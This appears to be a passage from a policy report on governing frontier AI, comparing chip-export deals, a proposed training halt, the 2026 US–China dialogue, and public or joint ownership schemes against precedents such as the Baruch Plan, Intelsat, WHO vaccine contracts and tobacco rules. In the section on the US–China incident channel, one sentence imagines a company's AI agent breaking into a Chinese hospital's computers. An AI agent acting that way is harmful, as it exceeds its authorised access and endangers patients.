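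Countries that buy chips but have no leading developers would be much easier to influence, which makes the arrangement look unfair. Belfield compares this with the complaint that the NPT lets five states keep weapons it denies to everyone else. He expects the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia to resent limits on their imports. He proposes offering them access to AI, training and computing power in return for following the rules. That might be a good bargain for some governments, but it would give them little say over where the limits are set.

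### A halt enforced by national law

Belfield wants governments to make frontier training safer, while Scher and colleagues want governments to stop it, possibly for decades. Their draft agreement would still apply to companies through national law, because each party must stop "any entity" under its jurisdiction from training above the strict limit. The phrase covers a private developer, a university and a foreign firm renting a local data centre, so a government could not comply just by closing its own projects.

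A developer could keep selling the models it had already trained, but it would lose the more capable ones its investors expected. Scher and colleagues accept that this would impose costs on industry and financial markets, that the United States would give up its lead, and that inspections might expose sensitive information. But they think racing towards superintelligence is more dangerous.

Better algorithms would gradually weaken a limit on the size of training runs, so the draft also restricts research that brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating harder to detect. States would ban this research by law and use interviews and whistleblowers to check whether companies obeyed. A government would have to control what a company's scientists studied, even when an experiment needed only a few chips.

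American courts might resist some of these restrictions, especially those on publishing. In 1979 the government used the Atomic Energy Act to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. It dropped the case six months later, after similar information had appeared elsewhere. The case suggests that the law can delay a publication, but a halt lasting decades would need researchers in many countries to keep quiet.

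Only the United States and China would sit on the agreement's Executive Council at first. Scher and colleagues argue that the two countries are essential to any deal, and that a small council could adapt the rules more quickly. The two could add other countries with enough power or influence over AI. But they would have to do more than control their own companies. Otherwise, Scher and colleagues estimate, developers elsewhere would probably catch up in a couple of years.

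The coalition would therefore offer other countries security and access to permitted AI, and it could use sanctions and visa bans against those that refused. As a last resort, it would disrupt a project heading towards superintelligence. A country with no frontier developers could face these measures without a vote. The Netherlands and Taiwan might get a seat because they control parts of the chip supply, but Kenya and Brazil have no similar bargaining power. This is a serious fairness objection, but the agreement would probably still work as long as the United States and China supported it.

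### The US–China dialogue of 2026

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, but on a much smaller scale. Avcioglu (2026) reports in *US can hold AI talks with China* that the two governments planned discussions when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Bessent said they would set up a protocol on best practices to keep AI models away from "non-state actors". He also said the talks were possible because the United States was ahead.

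In September Trump hosted Xi in Washington, and the White House announced a U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, so the talks are not necessarily limited to the future systems that Scher and colleagues fear. The dialogue's purpose is to "exchange views on risks and benefits", according to the White House fact sheet quoted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). The two governments also agreed on a direct channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other.

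In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the governments to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in control, and to alert each other to serious incidents. He did not commit the United States to any limit on development, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had already written in September that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", as Stan reports.

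The reported terms give companies no formal role. Nvidia's chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang, attended the summits in Beijing and Washington, but Nvidia did not become a party to the dialogue. In practice, the governments would need the developers' help, because companies run many of the tests that officials want to compare and may be the first to know about an incident. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, Washington could not warn Beijing until the company told it. The channel would therefore work much better if American law required developers to report such incidents immediately.

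Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a two-day Asia-Pacific summit. China promised more cooperation on AI in its official summary, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. The next day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks included this understanding. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that neither government had explained how it would work or how anyone would check compliance.

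Even if both countries keep this promise, it will have little effect on how companies develop AI. Like traditional arms control, it concerns military operations, which governments already command. Xi's reported position was broader. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese state news agency as saying he wanted the two countries to prevent security risks from AI and keep the technology "under human control". That could include commercial systems, but it includes no specific requirements for developers.

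On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI. This was a surprising change, because he had long argued that regulation would help China win. WGCU found no details of what the guardrails would require or when negotiations would start. According to VOA, Trump had said at the summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". He might see a deal between two leaders as different from global regulation, and such a deal could still be strict.

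Trump also has a strong reason to protect American developers from strict rules. At the same press conference he said "Whoever wins SI wins" and described the United States and China as the only leading players, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Cui Fan, a Chinese trade professor quoted in the article, thinks Washington wants to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. Bessent similarly told CNBC that American AI labs needed to maintain their lead.

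An equal limit on both countries might preserve that lead, since neither could use the pause to catch up. But the United States would have to trust that Chinese developers had stopped, and the dialogue does not yet include inspections. It is unclear whether officials held the separate exchange that the White House had promised by November. Trump and Xi had not yet defined their guardrails but planned to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

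## The case for public or joint ownership of frontier AI

National regulation leaves frontier AI under the control of companies that earn more by developing it further and usually know more about their models than any inspector. If the technology is dangerous enough, it may be safer for a public body to own and train the models. American officials and executives made a similar argument about atomic energy in 1946.

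### The Acheson-Lilienthal report and the Baruch Plan

In January 1946 a State Department committee asked five consultants how the world might control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, who ran a federal power agency, chaired the group, which also included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and three executives, from New Jersey Bell Telephone, Monsanto and General Electric. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) describes seven weeks of almost full-time work, including visits to the bomb project's sites at Oak Ridge and Los Alamos. It became known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, after Lilienthal and Dean Acheson, who chaired the State Department committee.

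The consultants first looked for an inspection system that would work while nations kept their own atomic industries, but they concluded that inspection could not be the main safeguard. Power stations and bombs need the same uranium and many of the same plants, so inspectors would often have to judge what a government intended to do with them. Governments would also compete for uranium and plants, because whoever had the most would be ahead if the treaty collapsed. And few good scientists would want to spend their careers auditing, so the inspectors would probably understand less than the people they inspected.

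The consultants proposed an international Atomic Development Authority, which would control the world's uranium and run every plant that could make bomb material. Nations and private firms could still do safer work, such as using radioactive isotopes in medicine. Acheson's committee thought such an authority was much better than an agency with "merely police-like powers". The authority would do its own research, which would help it recruit scientists who could recognise a secret bomb programme.

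Ownership would also make cheating easier to spot. According to *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the authority would know more about uranium deposits than any single nation could. If nobody else could lawfully mine uranium, any other mine would be suspicious, whatever its stated purpose. This would work less well for AI because companies would still need large data centres to serve customers, so a data centre would not be suspicious in itself.

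The United States would have given up a great deal. Acheson's committee estimated that even the first technical information the country would have to share could shorten another country's five-year bomb programme by a year. But the committee did not specify when the United States would stop making bombs.

The financier Bernard Baruch presented a version of the plan to the United Nations in June 1946. He added punishments for violators that the Soviet Union and other permanent members of the Security Council could not veto. The Soviet Union wanted governments to ban and destroy atomic weapons first and agree on controls later. It abstained when a UN commission endorsed the American plan that December, and the plan went no further. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

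Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, conclude that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Zaidi and Dafoe, whose work she also reviews, give other reasons for its failure, including fears about sovereignty, too much secrecy and American domestic politics. A fairer plan might also have failed, because Stalin had ordered an urgent bomb programme in August 1945, before the consultants met.

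### Intelsat and its two linked agreements

Governments managed to share ownership of communications satellites. In 1960 the telephone company AT&T told American regulators that it planned a global satellite system. The US government feared a monopoly that would mainly serve rich countries, and wanted a system that would win friends in poorer ones during the Cold War. In 1962 Congress created the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), a private company with a public mission. Telecommunications companies received half its shares and the public could buy the rest. The president appointed three of its 15 directors.

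Two years later, the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries founded the organisation that became Intelsat. It used a two-tier system of linked agreements. Governments signed the first, which set out Intelsat's purpose and structure. Each government, or the telecommunications company or agency it chose to do the work, then signed the second, which covered money and operations. COMSAT signed for the United States, and the Post Office, then a government department, signed for Britain.

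Under the permanent rules, which took effect in 1973, each signatory's share of the investment followed its share of the system's use. Its votes followed its investment, but no signatory could cast more than 40 percent of the total, and the others divided any excess equally. Suppose that five signatories had invested $1 billion between them:

| Signatory | Share of use | Investment | Share of votes |
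|---|---|---|---|
| United States (COMSAT) | 52% | $520 million | 40% |
| Britain | 18% | $180 million | 21% |
| France | 12% | $120 million | 15% |
| Japan | 10% | $100 million | 13% |
| Brazil | 8% | $80 million | 11% |

COMSAT would receive 52 percent of the returns but could not make decisions alone. If Brazil's share of use rose to 10 percent the next year and COMSAT's fell to 50 percent, Brazil's signatory would buy $20 million of the investment from COMSAT. Countries that used the satellites more would therefore invest more and gain influence over them.

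Intelsat's temporary rules of 1964 had favored the United States more. It started with about 60 percent of the votes and could never fall below half, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). Important decisions needed its votes plus another 12.5 percent, so it had to win over at least some European members. If members could not agree on a budget or launch within 60 days, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 percent, the combined share of Canada, Japan and Australia. In practice, most decisions were unanimous.

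Intelsat hired companies to build its satellites and reached every inhabited continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. Regional satellites and fibre-optic cables later took much of its business. It had to charge rich and poor countries the same prices, so competition in rich countries pushed prices down everywhere. The United States also had less reason to court developing countries after the Cold War, and the members turned Intelsat into a private company in 2001.

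Intelsat is a useful precedent for AI because it gave private companies contracts and let them invest in a system that governments controlled. But taking over the work of frontier AI developers would be much harder than building a satellite network before AT&T could. AT&T had only planned its global network and would have needed the government's rockets to launch it. Frontier AI developers already have products and customers, and private companies own almost all the advanced chips.

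### Four ways to take over frontier AI

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) is the proposal closest to the Atomic Development Authority. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that can do roughly everything people can do with their minds. Under the proposal, states would create the only organisation in the world legally allowed to develop advanced AI. It would work in one highly secure facility, perhaps in Singapore. Member states would forbid anyone else from training a model with more than about 10²⁴ operations and would require cloud companies to block larger runs.

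The consortium would start with narrow scientific tools, such as those for medical research, and build more general systems only if it judged them safe. Member states would share the benefits. It would recruit from around the world, according to *Taking control* (2023), which also supports creating the consortium. Under the proposal by Hausenloy and colleagues, researchers would sign secrecy agreements and could face prison for breaking them. Companies could keep selling narrow products, but the proposal includes no compensation for the frontier business they would lose.

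Belfield would give existing companies a larger role. He proposes a public-private partnership led by the United States with its allies, similar to the programme that built the F-35 fighter. Companies and governments would invest together, and the companies would share the profits. The US government would make the final decisions, but allies and companies could object or leave. American security agencies would guard the data centres.

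The partnership would begin with one pilot model. If that went well, chipmakers might sell it their newest chips first, and eventually sell them exclusively to the partnership for a period. Other developers could join, train smaller models or build on the partnership's models. Belfield says this would not ban private frontier training, but the effect would be nearly the same for a company that could not buy the necessary chips.

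The proposal closest to Intelsat is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The United States would found the project with Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The project would own the models but hire one or more companies, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, to develop them. It would pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. Member states would forbid other runs above 10²⁷ operations unless the project approved them.

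The United States would hold 52 percent of the project's shares and the other founders 15 percent between them. Another 10 percent would go to countries that did not train frontier models without permission. Other countries, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23 percent, but only countries could vote.

Major decisions, such as releasing a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of six of the nine founders. If every share counted, the United States and all the other founders would together have 67 percent, just enough to pass the vote. But if companies bought the whole 23 percent and their shares were not counted, the United States alone would have 52 of the remaining 77, or about 68 percent. The only real check on it would then be the need for other founders' consent.

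A national project would not need other countries' approval. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. It suggested giving AI companies long-term government contracts, which would not require the state to own them. A government could go further and buy or seize a developer, taking over its models and staff.

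The US government could also take control of AI developers gradually. In 2025 it acquired about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel and took a "golden share" in US Steel that lets the president veto some of the company's decisions. A similar veto over an AI developer, together with security clearances for its staff and large military contracts, could give officials most of the control that ownership would. The government can also apply pressure as a customer, as the Pentagon did in its dispute with Anthropic.

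These proposals would treat companies and their rivals very differently:

| Proposal | Who holds the weights | Who employs the researchers | What shareholders receive | What happens to rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multinational consortium | The consortium | The consortium | No payment, but companies keep their narrow products | Members outlaw their large training runs |
| Allied partnership | The partnership, which may send copies to licensed companies | Mainly the partner companies | A share of the profits | They wait longer for new chips, or join |
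| Intelsat-based project | The project, with encrypted parts held by each founder | The companies it hires | Income from contracts and any shares their companies buy | Members restrict large runs; countries that ignore the limit lose AI trade |
| Full nationalisation | The government | The government or a contractor | Compensation, unless the state seizes the company without paying | Domestic rivals face national law; foreign ones continue |
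| Gradual control | The company | The company | They keep their shares but have less say | Domestic rivals may face similar pressure; foreign ones continue |

### Power without a profit motive

A public owner might be more cautious than a company because it would not need to sell its next model, but governments have other reasons to take risks. In December 1949, operators at Hanford, the US government's plutonium works, released radioactive iodine into the air in a secret experiment so that the Air Force could practise detecting Soviet plutonium plants. People living nearby did not learn about the release until 1986.

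The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until Congress voted in 1974 to split the agency. A public AI project would need a similar separation from the start, because the officials responsible for getting results should not also decide whether a model is safe.

The more serious danger is that a government could use the most capable AI to escape control by voters, courts or other countries. Belfield rates a purely national project as the most open to misuse and the most likely to cause conflict. He rates private projects worst on safety and security, and an allied project best on most counts but least feasible. These are his own judgements, but they suggest that replacing private projects with a national one could improve safety and security while increasing the risk of misuse and conflict.

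Allies would be a better check if they could stop the project without American permission. Britain and Canada contributed research and scientists to the Manhattan Project, but the United States denied them access to the bomb after the war. To avoid a repeat, Forethought proposes putting half of the data centres outside the United States and giving the leaders of every founding country access to switches that shut down the chips. The project would also need the consent of six founding countries to decrypt the model weights.

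These safeguards might make a sudden American takeover harder, but would be difficult to rely on during a crisis. Using a model requires decrypting it, and someone inside the data centre might copy it then. American forces could also occupy the data centres in the United States and try to disable the switches. Forethought recommends dividing the encrypted weights only if this proves technically feasible.

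Power is already concentrated in a few companies, and Belfield estimates that a joint project might reduce the number of frontier projects from perhaps four to one. That would still be a large change, because when several companies compete, researchers who disagree with one can leave for another, and customers can compare their models. A single project would offer neither option unless its rules protected outside testing and internal dissent.

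### Researchers and shareholders

Governments would struggle to recruit enough researchers. According to Chesterman, the number of AI research posts in universities barely grew after 2006, while the number in industry increased eightfold. In 2021 the US government spent $1.5 billion on civilian academic AI research, about as much as Google spent on DeepMind alone.

Strict security would make recruitment harder still. Belfield describes government facilities where staff work in windowless rooms without their own phones, and where foreigners often cannot work at all. Officials may ask about employees' debts, drug use and sex lives. Many AI researchers also hold company shares that could make them rich, which a civil service salary would not replace. Hausenloy and colleagues propose barring people who leave the consortium from doing similar work elsewhere. California generally does not enforce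 noncompete clauses, so many researchers there have never had to accept one.

Contracts with existing companies would solve much of this problem, but they would also bring back some of the incentives that public ownership was supposed to remove. In the Forethought plan, companies that bought shares would earn more if the project's models sold well, so they might press for an early release even though they had no vote. A fixed fee like DuPont's at Hanford would give them less reason to do this, provided they could not also buy shares.

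Ending competition might slow safety research as well as dangerous development. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that several independent groups would probably make faster progress on safety, and suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories as an alternative to one site. A network seems better than one laboratory with one theory of how to make AI safe, although each additional site would give spies another place to steal from.

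Compensation could be the largest cost, because the US Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes. Belfield estimates that buying the leading AI companies would cost trillions of dollars, and expects fierce legal and political opposition if the government refused to pay market value. A president probably could not take over the companies alone. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that Harry Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without approval from Congress.

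Banning private frontier training could cost a government much less than buying the companies. In 1887 the Supreme Court denied compensation to a Kansas brewer whose brewery had lost most of its value when the state banned alcohol. American courts protect owners somewhat better today, but a developer under such a ban would still have its chips, existing models and customers, so its claim to compensation might be weak even if its share price collapsed.

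Public ownership would still be politically difficult. Belfield notes that technology companies make up about a third of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, so a collapse in their value would hurt many people's pensions. Paying full market value would avoid some of that harm, but the government might then be paying for expected profits from future models that it was about to forbid. Forethought's plan is a cheaper compromise that would let companies buy shares in the public project and receive part of its profits.

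### Rivals outside the project

Public ownership might slow the race between companies while speeding up the race between countries. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude from the Baruch Plan that rivals are unlikely to accept a scheme that preserves one country's lead. An allied AI project without China would preserve such a lead, and Belfield expects it to keep China behind by restricting its access to advanced chips.

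Forethought would let China join later and give it a small share of the profits if it stopped training frontier models. Cooperating countries would share 10 percent, with half divided equally and half by population. If every country qualified, China would receive about 0.9 percent of the project's profits, compared with 52 percent for the United States. China could buy more shares, but the United States would keep its majority. This offer seems unlikely to persuade China to give up its own developers.

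Belfield argues that an allied project would frighten China less than a purely American one. Hiding a training run or planning a surprise attack would be harder if several governments and companies had to know about it. The partners could also send China edited test results and notice of large training runs. Sharing this information might help in a crisis, but China would still have to trust a group of rivals with a technology that could threaten its security.

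The consortium would be fairer, because China could help found it and share control. Hausenloy and colleagues do not try to show that such a deal is politically feasible, and the failure of the Baruch Plan is discouraging. Forethought prefers an allied project, partly because it seems easier to achieve. Forethought accepts that larger training runs would bring AGI sooner, in return for a lead that would let the project slow down or stop at dangerous moments.

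A project's lead over its rivals only helps if its leaders are willing to use it to pause. The Manhattan Project began largely because scientists feared a German bomb. By late 1944 Allied investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near building one, but the project continued. Joseph Rotblat is the only one of its scientists known to have left for that reason. The leaders of an AI project might be equally reluctant to pause after spending hundreds of billions of dollars.

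China could also respond by combining its own developers into a state project. The Soviet Union set up a rival to Intelsat in 1971, but that system stayed small, partly because most long-distance Soviet communications were domestic. China has much more reason to compete over AI, and it already has companies that can build frontier models.

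## Should companies sign agreements alongside states?

Governments that cannot or will not take over frontier AI could ask the companies that own it to sign an agreement with them. Intelsat's telephone companies did something like this, although they signed only the commercial half of the arrangement. Supporters think rules on AI will fail unless the companies that control the technology help write them and promise to follow them. Opponents think companies should obey the rules but not help write them.

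### The argument for a seat at the table

*The AI power paradox* (Bremmer and Suleyman, 2023) makes the best-known case for including companies. Ian Bremmer is a political scientist who founded the consultancy Eurasia Group. Mustafa Suleyman co-founded DeepMind and was running another AI developer, Inflection AI, when they wrote the article, so his company might have been a signatory.

One argument for having companies sign is that the few companies that control AI outside China guard their algorithms and computing power so closely that nobody else understands most of what they are building. An agreement made only by governments would therefore exclude the people who would have to carry it out.

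Bremmer and Suleyman would have AI companies take part in international summits and sign any agreements that result. States would keep a final veto and settle some questions alone. Scientists, trade unions and campaign groups would also have seats. Developers would have to show that their systems were reasonably safe, and regulators could examine the most important models directly. Bremmer and Suleyman welcome the voluntary safety pledges that Inflection and six other developers had made that July, but do not accept them as a substitute for binding law.

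Part of the argument rests on experience with earlier digital technologies. Governments gave companies too much freedom, then reacted harshly when the companies overstepped. Bremmer and Suleyman think that involving AI developers from the start would improve cooperation and reduce the need for expensive legal fights.

They also propose three international bodies. A scientific panel like the one on climate change would establish the facts about AI. A second body would help the United States and China prevent an arms race, perhaps by monitoring chips and data centres. A Geotechnology Stability Board would respond to crises, deal directly with the largest companies, and stop them from hiding behind the country where they are registered.

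The model for the third body is the Financial Stability Board, which brings together central banks, finance ministries and regulators. The banks they oversee are not members. The board publishes a yearly list of banks whose collapse would endanger the world's financial system, and national regulators make those banks hold extra capital. Banks comment on draft rules and lobby hard over them, but do not sign them. This suggests that an international body can deal with powerful companies without making them signatories, as long as its members have regulators who understand the industry. Bremmer and Suleyman would reply that governments do not yet understand AI well enough.

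Many governments would also have to change their practices. Chesterman writes that organisations like the UN are often strongly opposed to letting companies participate directly. The General Assembly's first resolution on AI, in March 2024, only encouraged the private sector to follow the law.

### Contracts with vaccine makers

A company can sign an agreement with a government without turning it into a treaty. In 1933 Iran granted an oil concession to the company that later became BP. When Iran nationalised the industry in 1951, Britain argued that the concession was also a treaty between the two governments. The next year, the International Court of Justice ruled that the concession was only a contract between a government and a foreign company. Such a contract can still be binding, but its value depends on who can enforce it.

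The World Health Organization (WHO) uses contracts with companies to share influenza vaccines. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending it bird flu samples after learning that an Australian company had used an Indonesian virus to develop a vaccine that Indonesians might not be able to afford. In 2011 WHO's members agreed on a framework for sharing both viruses and vaccines. The framework is not a treaty, but companies that receive the viruses have to sign binding contracts.

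WHO's *Standard Material Transfer Agreements (SMTA2) and other contracts* explains that the requirement covers anyone outside its laboratory network who receives an influenza virus with pandemic potential. Universities need only consider offering something in return. Under the model contract that WHO publishes, a maker of vaccines or antiviral drugs must choose at least two of these commitments:

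- donate at least 10 percent of its pandemic vaccine as it comes off the production line;
- reserve at least 10 percent for WHO at affordable prices;
- donate an agreed number of courses of antiviral drugs;
- reserve an agreed number of courses at affordable prices;
- license its technology to manufacturers in developing countries on fair terms;
- license its technology without charging royalties.

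Companies can negotiate the vaccine percentages between 5 and 20 percent. Suppose a company makes 200 million doses during a pandemic. If it chose the first two commitments at 10 percent each, it would donate 20 million doses and sell WHO another 20 million cheaply. If it negotiated a 5 percent donation and chose a technology licence as its second commitment, it would donate only 10 million. In either case WHO would receive doses during production, rather than waiting, as it did in the 2009 pandemic, for rich countries to decide what they could spare.

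Disputes go to binding arbitration. A company can usually share the virus only with someone who has also signed a contract with WHO. In 2019 member states closed a loophole by extending the requirement to manufacturers that pay another laboratory to work with the virus for them.

WHO has signed contracts with 15 makers of vaccines and antivirals, including five multinationals. The contracts cover about 11 percent of future pandemic vaccine production, according to WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation*. Manufacturers that use the laboratory network have also paid $350 million towards preparing for a pandemic. *Message from the Head of the PIP Framework Secretariat, Anne Huvos* calls the PIP Framework the only working global system of its kind in public health. That seems fair, but no influenza pandemic has tested the contracts yet.

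Even a willing company might be unable to keep its agreement. India restricted vaccine exports in 2021, and the Serum Institute of India fell far behind on the COVID-19 vaccines it had promised to poorer countries. The same could happen with a future influenza contract, because WHO's agreement with a manufacturer does not prevent the manufacturer's government from blocking exports.

Companies may also stop needing the virus samples. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine from a published genetic sequence before it had any physical virus. If a company can do the same with influenza, it may never have to sign an agreement.

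### The unfinished pandemic agreement

WHO's members tried to extend these contracts to other diseases in the Pandemic Agreement of May 2025. In a pandemic, each participating manufacturer would aim to give WHO rapid access to 20 percent of its vaccines, drugs and tests. It would donate at least half of that share and sell the rest at affordable prices. The rules for less serious international emergencies are weaker. According to TWN, an advocacy group for developing countries, African governments first asked that companies donate 20 percent of production in those emergencies, then 15 percent, but the final text provides only for "options" for access under binding contracts.

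Governments left the details to an annex of the WHO Pandemic Agreement, and they cannot sign or ratify the agreement until they finish the annex (Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations*). They missed their first deadline, in May 2026. Nine rounds of talks have failed to produce a deal, and more are planned for early 2027 (News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*). In November, they promised to finish by May 2027 (WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

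Contracts are one of the main obstacles. Developing countries jointly pushed for binding ones at the September talks (Cullinan, 2026, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*). Richer countries want to let people use genetic sequences anonymously, according to *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* (Hindustan Times). If they succeed, WHO may not know which companies have used a sequence and owe something in return.

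An international AI body would also need something that companies wanted. If the exporting countries adopted something like Belfield's chip agreement, the body could perhaps require developers to sign a contract before buying large numbers of advanced chips. But a developer that already had enough chips could keep training without signing anything, much as a vaccine company could work from a published sequence.

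### Seabed contracts and The Metals Company

Companies that want to explore the international seabed need both a sponsoring state and a contract with the International Seabed Authority (ISA), which the law of the sea convention created to manage mining there. A contract to explore for metal-rich nodules lasts 15 years and gives the company exclusive rights over an area that can be as large as Panama. In return, the company files yearly reports, hands over environmental data and trains people from developing countries.

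The ISA can fine a company that breaks its contract, or end the contract for serious and persistent violations. The company can also sue the ISA before the chamber that gave the 2011 opinion on sponsoring states. Few private firms have such clear rights and duties under an international regime.

Only member states vote on the ISA's rules, but companies have found other ways to influence those rules. Nauru Ocean Resources belongs to a Canadian firm now called The Metals Company. In 2019 that firm's chief executive, Gerard Barron, addressed the ISA's council from Nauru's seat. In 2021 Nauru invoked a clause that gave the ISA two years to finish its rules for commercial mining, and the ISA missed that deadline.

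In March 2025, while the rules were still unfinished, The Metals Company announced that it would seek permission from the United States instead. The United States has never joined the convention, and a 1980 American law lets it license its own companies to mine the international seabed. In April, President Trump ordered officials to speed up such licences. Within a week, the firm's American subsidiary applied to mine an area that overlapped the one Nauru Ocean Resources had explored under its ISA contract.

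China and many other governments objected. Under the convention, nobody can acquire rights to these minerals except by its rules, but the United States does not accept that this binds states that have not joined. In July 2025 the ISA's council asked for an investigation into whether contractors had broken their obligations. The ISA could end the subsidiaries' contracts, but this is a weak threat against a company that plans to mine without those contracts.

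Other governments may have more influence than the ISA. The Metals Company relied on a Swiss engineering firm for its ship and planned to process nodules in Japan. Canada, Switzerland and Japan are all parties to the convention, so they could try to stop their companies from helping. Governments could put similar pressure on an AI developer that left an agreement, since it would still need chips made in Taiwan with Dutch machines.

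The Metals Company had to look for a government outside the regime. OpenAI and Anthropic are already American, so they could stay where they are if the United States refused to join an AI agreement or later left it. A contract with an international body would still formally bind them, but would be hard to enforce if American law allowed what the contract prohibited. A company could also join for a few years, learn from shared safety research and then leave, much as The Metals Company kept what it had learned about the seabed.

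### The Paris and Christchurch Calls

States and companies have found it much easier to sign political pledges together. France launched the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace in November 2018, after working closely with Microsoft. Its nine principles include protecting elections from foreign interference and preventing the spread of malicious software. Hundreds of companies and about 80 states have joined. The United States did not join until 2021, and China and Russia have not joined.

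The Christchurch Call followed a mass shooting at two mosques in New Zealand in March 2019. The gunman killed 51 people and streamed part of the attack on Facebook, which removed 1.5 million copies of the video in the next 24 hours. Two months later, New Zealand and France persuaded other governments and companies including Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Twitter to promise to act against terrorist content. The United States declined to join at first because of concerns about free speech, but joined in 2021.

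Besides signing, the companies expanded a shared database of digital fingerprints that helps them recognise known terrorist videos, and they agreed on how to warn each other during an attack. When a gunman streamed his killing of ten people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, in 2022, the platform Twitch cut off the stream within two minutes. But someone had already saved a copy, and people watched it more than three million times on another site.

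Neither Call has inspectors or penalties. A signatory that cuts its safety staff may face public criticism but no legal claim. Neither agreement could compel other companies to join, which mattered in Buffalo because one careless site was enough to spread the video. The AI safety commitments that companies made in Seoul in 2024 are the same kind of agreement.

| Agreement | What a company gains by signing | What can happen if it breaks its promise |
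|---|---|---|
| Pandemic influenza contract | Virus samples | Binding arbitration |
| Seabed contract | Exclusive rights to explore an area | Fines, or loss of the contract |
| Paris Call | A better reputation | Public criticism |
| Christchurch Call | A better reputation, and help from other companies in a crisis | Public criticism |

### Why tobacco companies have no seat

Article 5.3 of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, which took effect in 2005, requires the treaty's parties to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's commercial interests. The negotiators had good reason to distrust the industry, because a 2000 inquiry into its internal documents had found that cigarette companies worked for years to undermine WHO, partly through consultants who hid who was paying them.

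Guidelines from 2008 describe a "fundamental and irreconcilable conflict" between the tobacco industry and public health. The guidelines say officials should meet tobacco companies only when necessary for regulation, and should make those meetings public. Governments should reject partnerships and voluntary codes, keep people with industry ties out of tobacco policy, and require companies to disclose their lobbying. The guidelines also apply to state-owned firms.

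Uganda wrote many of these rules into a law in 2015. British American Tobacco's Ugandan subsidiary challenged the law, but the Constitutional Court dismissed the case in 2019. Other governments have been less careful. In 2017 the press revealed that Britain's high commissioner in Bangladesh had lobbied ministers there on behalf of British American Tobacco in a tax dispute, even though Britain is a party to the convention.

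Cigarette companies have also kept trying to influence the convention's meetings, despite being excluded from them. In 2017 Reuters published internal documents from Philip Morris International that described a campaign to weaken the treaty. One aim was to get more delegates from trade and finance ministries, who might be friendlier than health officials.

An international coalition of anti-tobacco groups ranks countries by how much the industry interferes in their policies. In the 2023 ranking, more countries' scores worsened than improved. The groups are not neutral, but their reports at least suggest that many governments do not follow Article 5.3 closely. China has a particular difficulty because the same state organisation regulates tobacco and runs the world's largest cigarette maker.

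Tobacco use has nevertheless fallen, from about a third of the world's adults in 2000 to about a fifth today. Taxes, advertising bans and smoke-free laws probably caused most of the decline. Article 5.3 may have helped governments pass these measures, but it is very hard to know how much.

An AI version of Article 5.3 of the tobacco treaty would rule out much of what governments do now. American officials examine frontier models before release under a voluntary arrangement. Under the tobacco guidelines, they would be expected to replace it with a law, and until that law passed, they might know less about the most capable models than they do today. Governments also buy AI for their armies and tax offices, so they could not limit contact with these companies as strictly as they do with cigarette makers.

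### Regulatory capture and monopoly

Regulatory capture happens when an agency starts to serve the industry it regulates. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because they can use it to keep competitors out. A rule may be worth billions to a few companies and cost each member of the public very little, so the companies have far more reason to lobby over it.

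Strict rules could benefit large AI companies by putting a heavier burden on their smaller competitors. If complying with a licence costs $20 million a year, a developer with $20 billion in revenue can easily afford it, but a start-up with $30 million could go out of business. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the US Senate to create a licensing agency in May 2023, some critics accused him of trying to block competitors. He had suggested exempting smaller companies, which weakens the accusation. A month later, Time reported that OpenAI had privately pressed the EU to soften its AI Act. Chesterman writes that technology companies increasingly accept the need for regulation in theory while opposing specific proposals.

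Bremmer and Suleyman told governments to guard against capture, and their main safeguard was that states would keep the final say. Bremmer has since become much more worried about who controls the state. In *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question* (2025), he warned that some American technology leaders had gone from trying to escape government to trying to take it over, and were "writing their own rules". If he is right, a government veto would offer little protection, because the companies could influence both sides of the negotiation.

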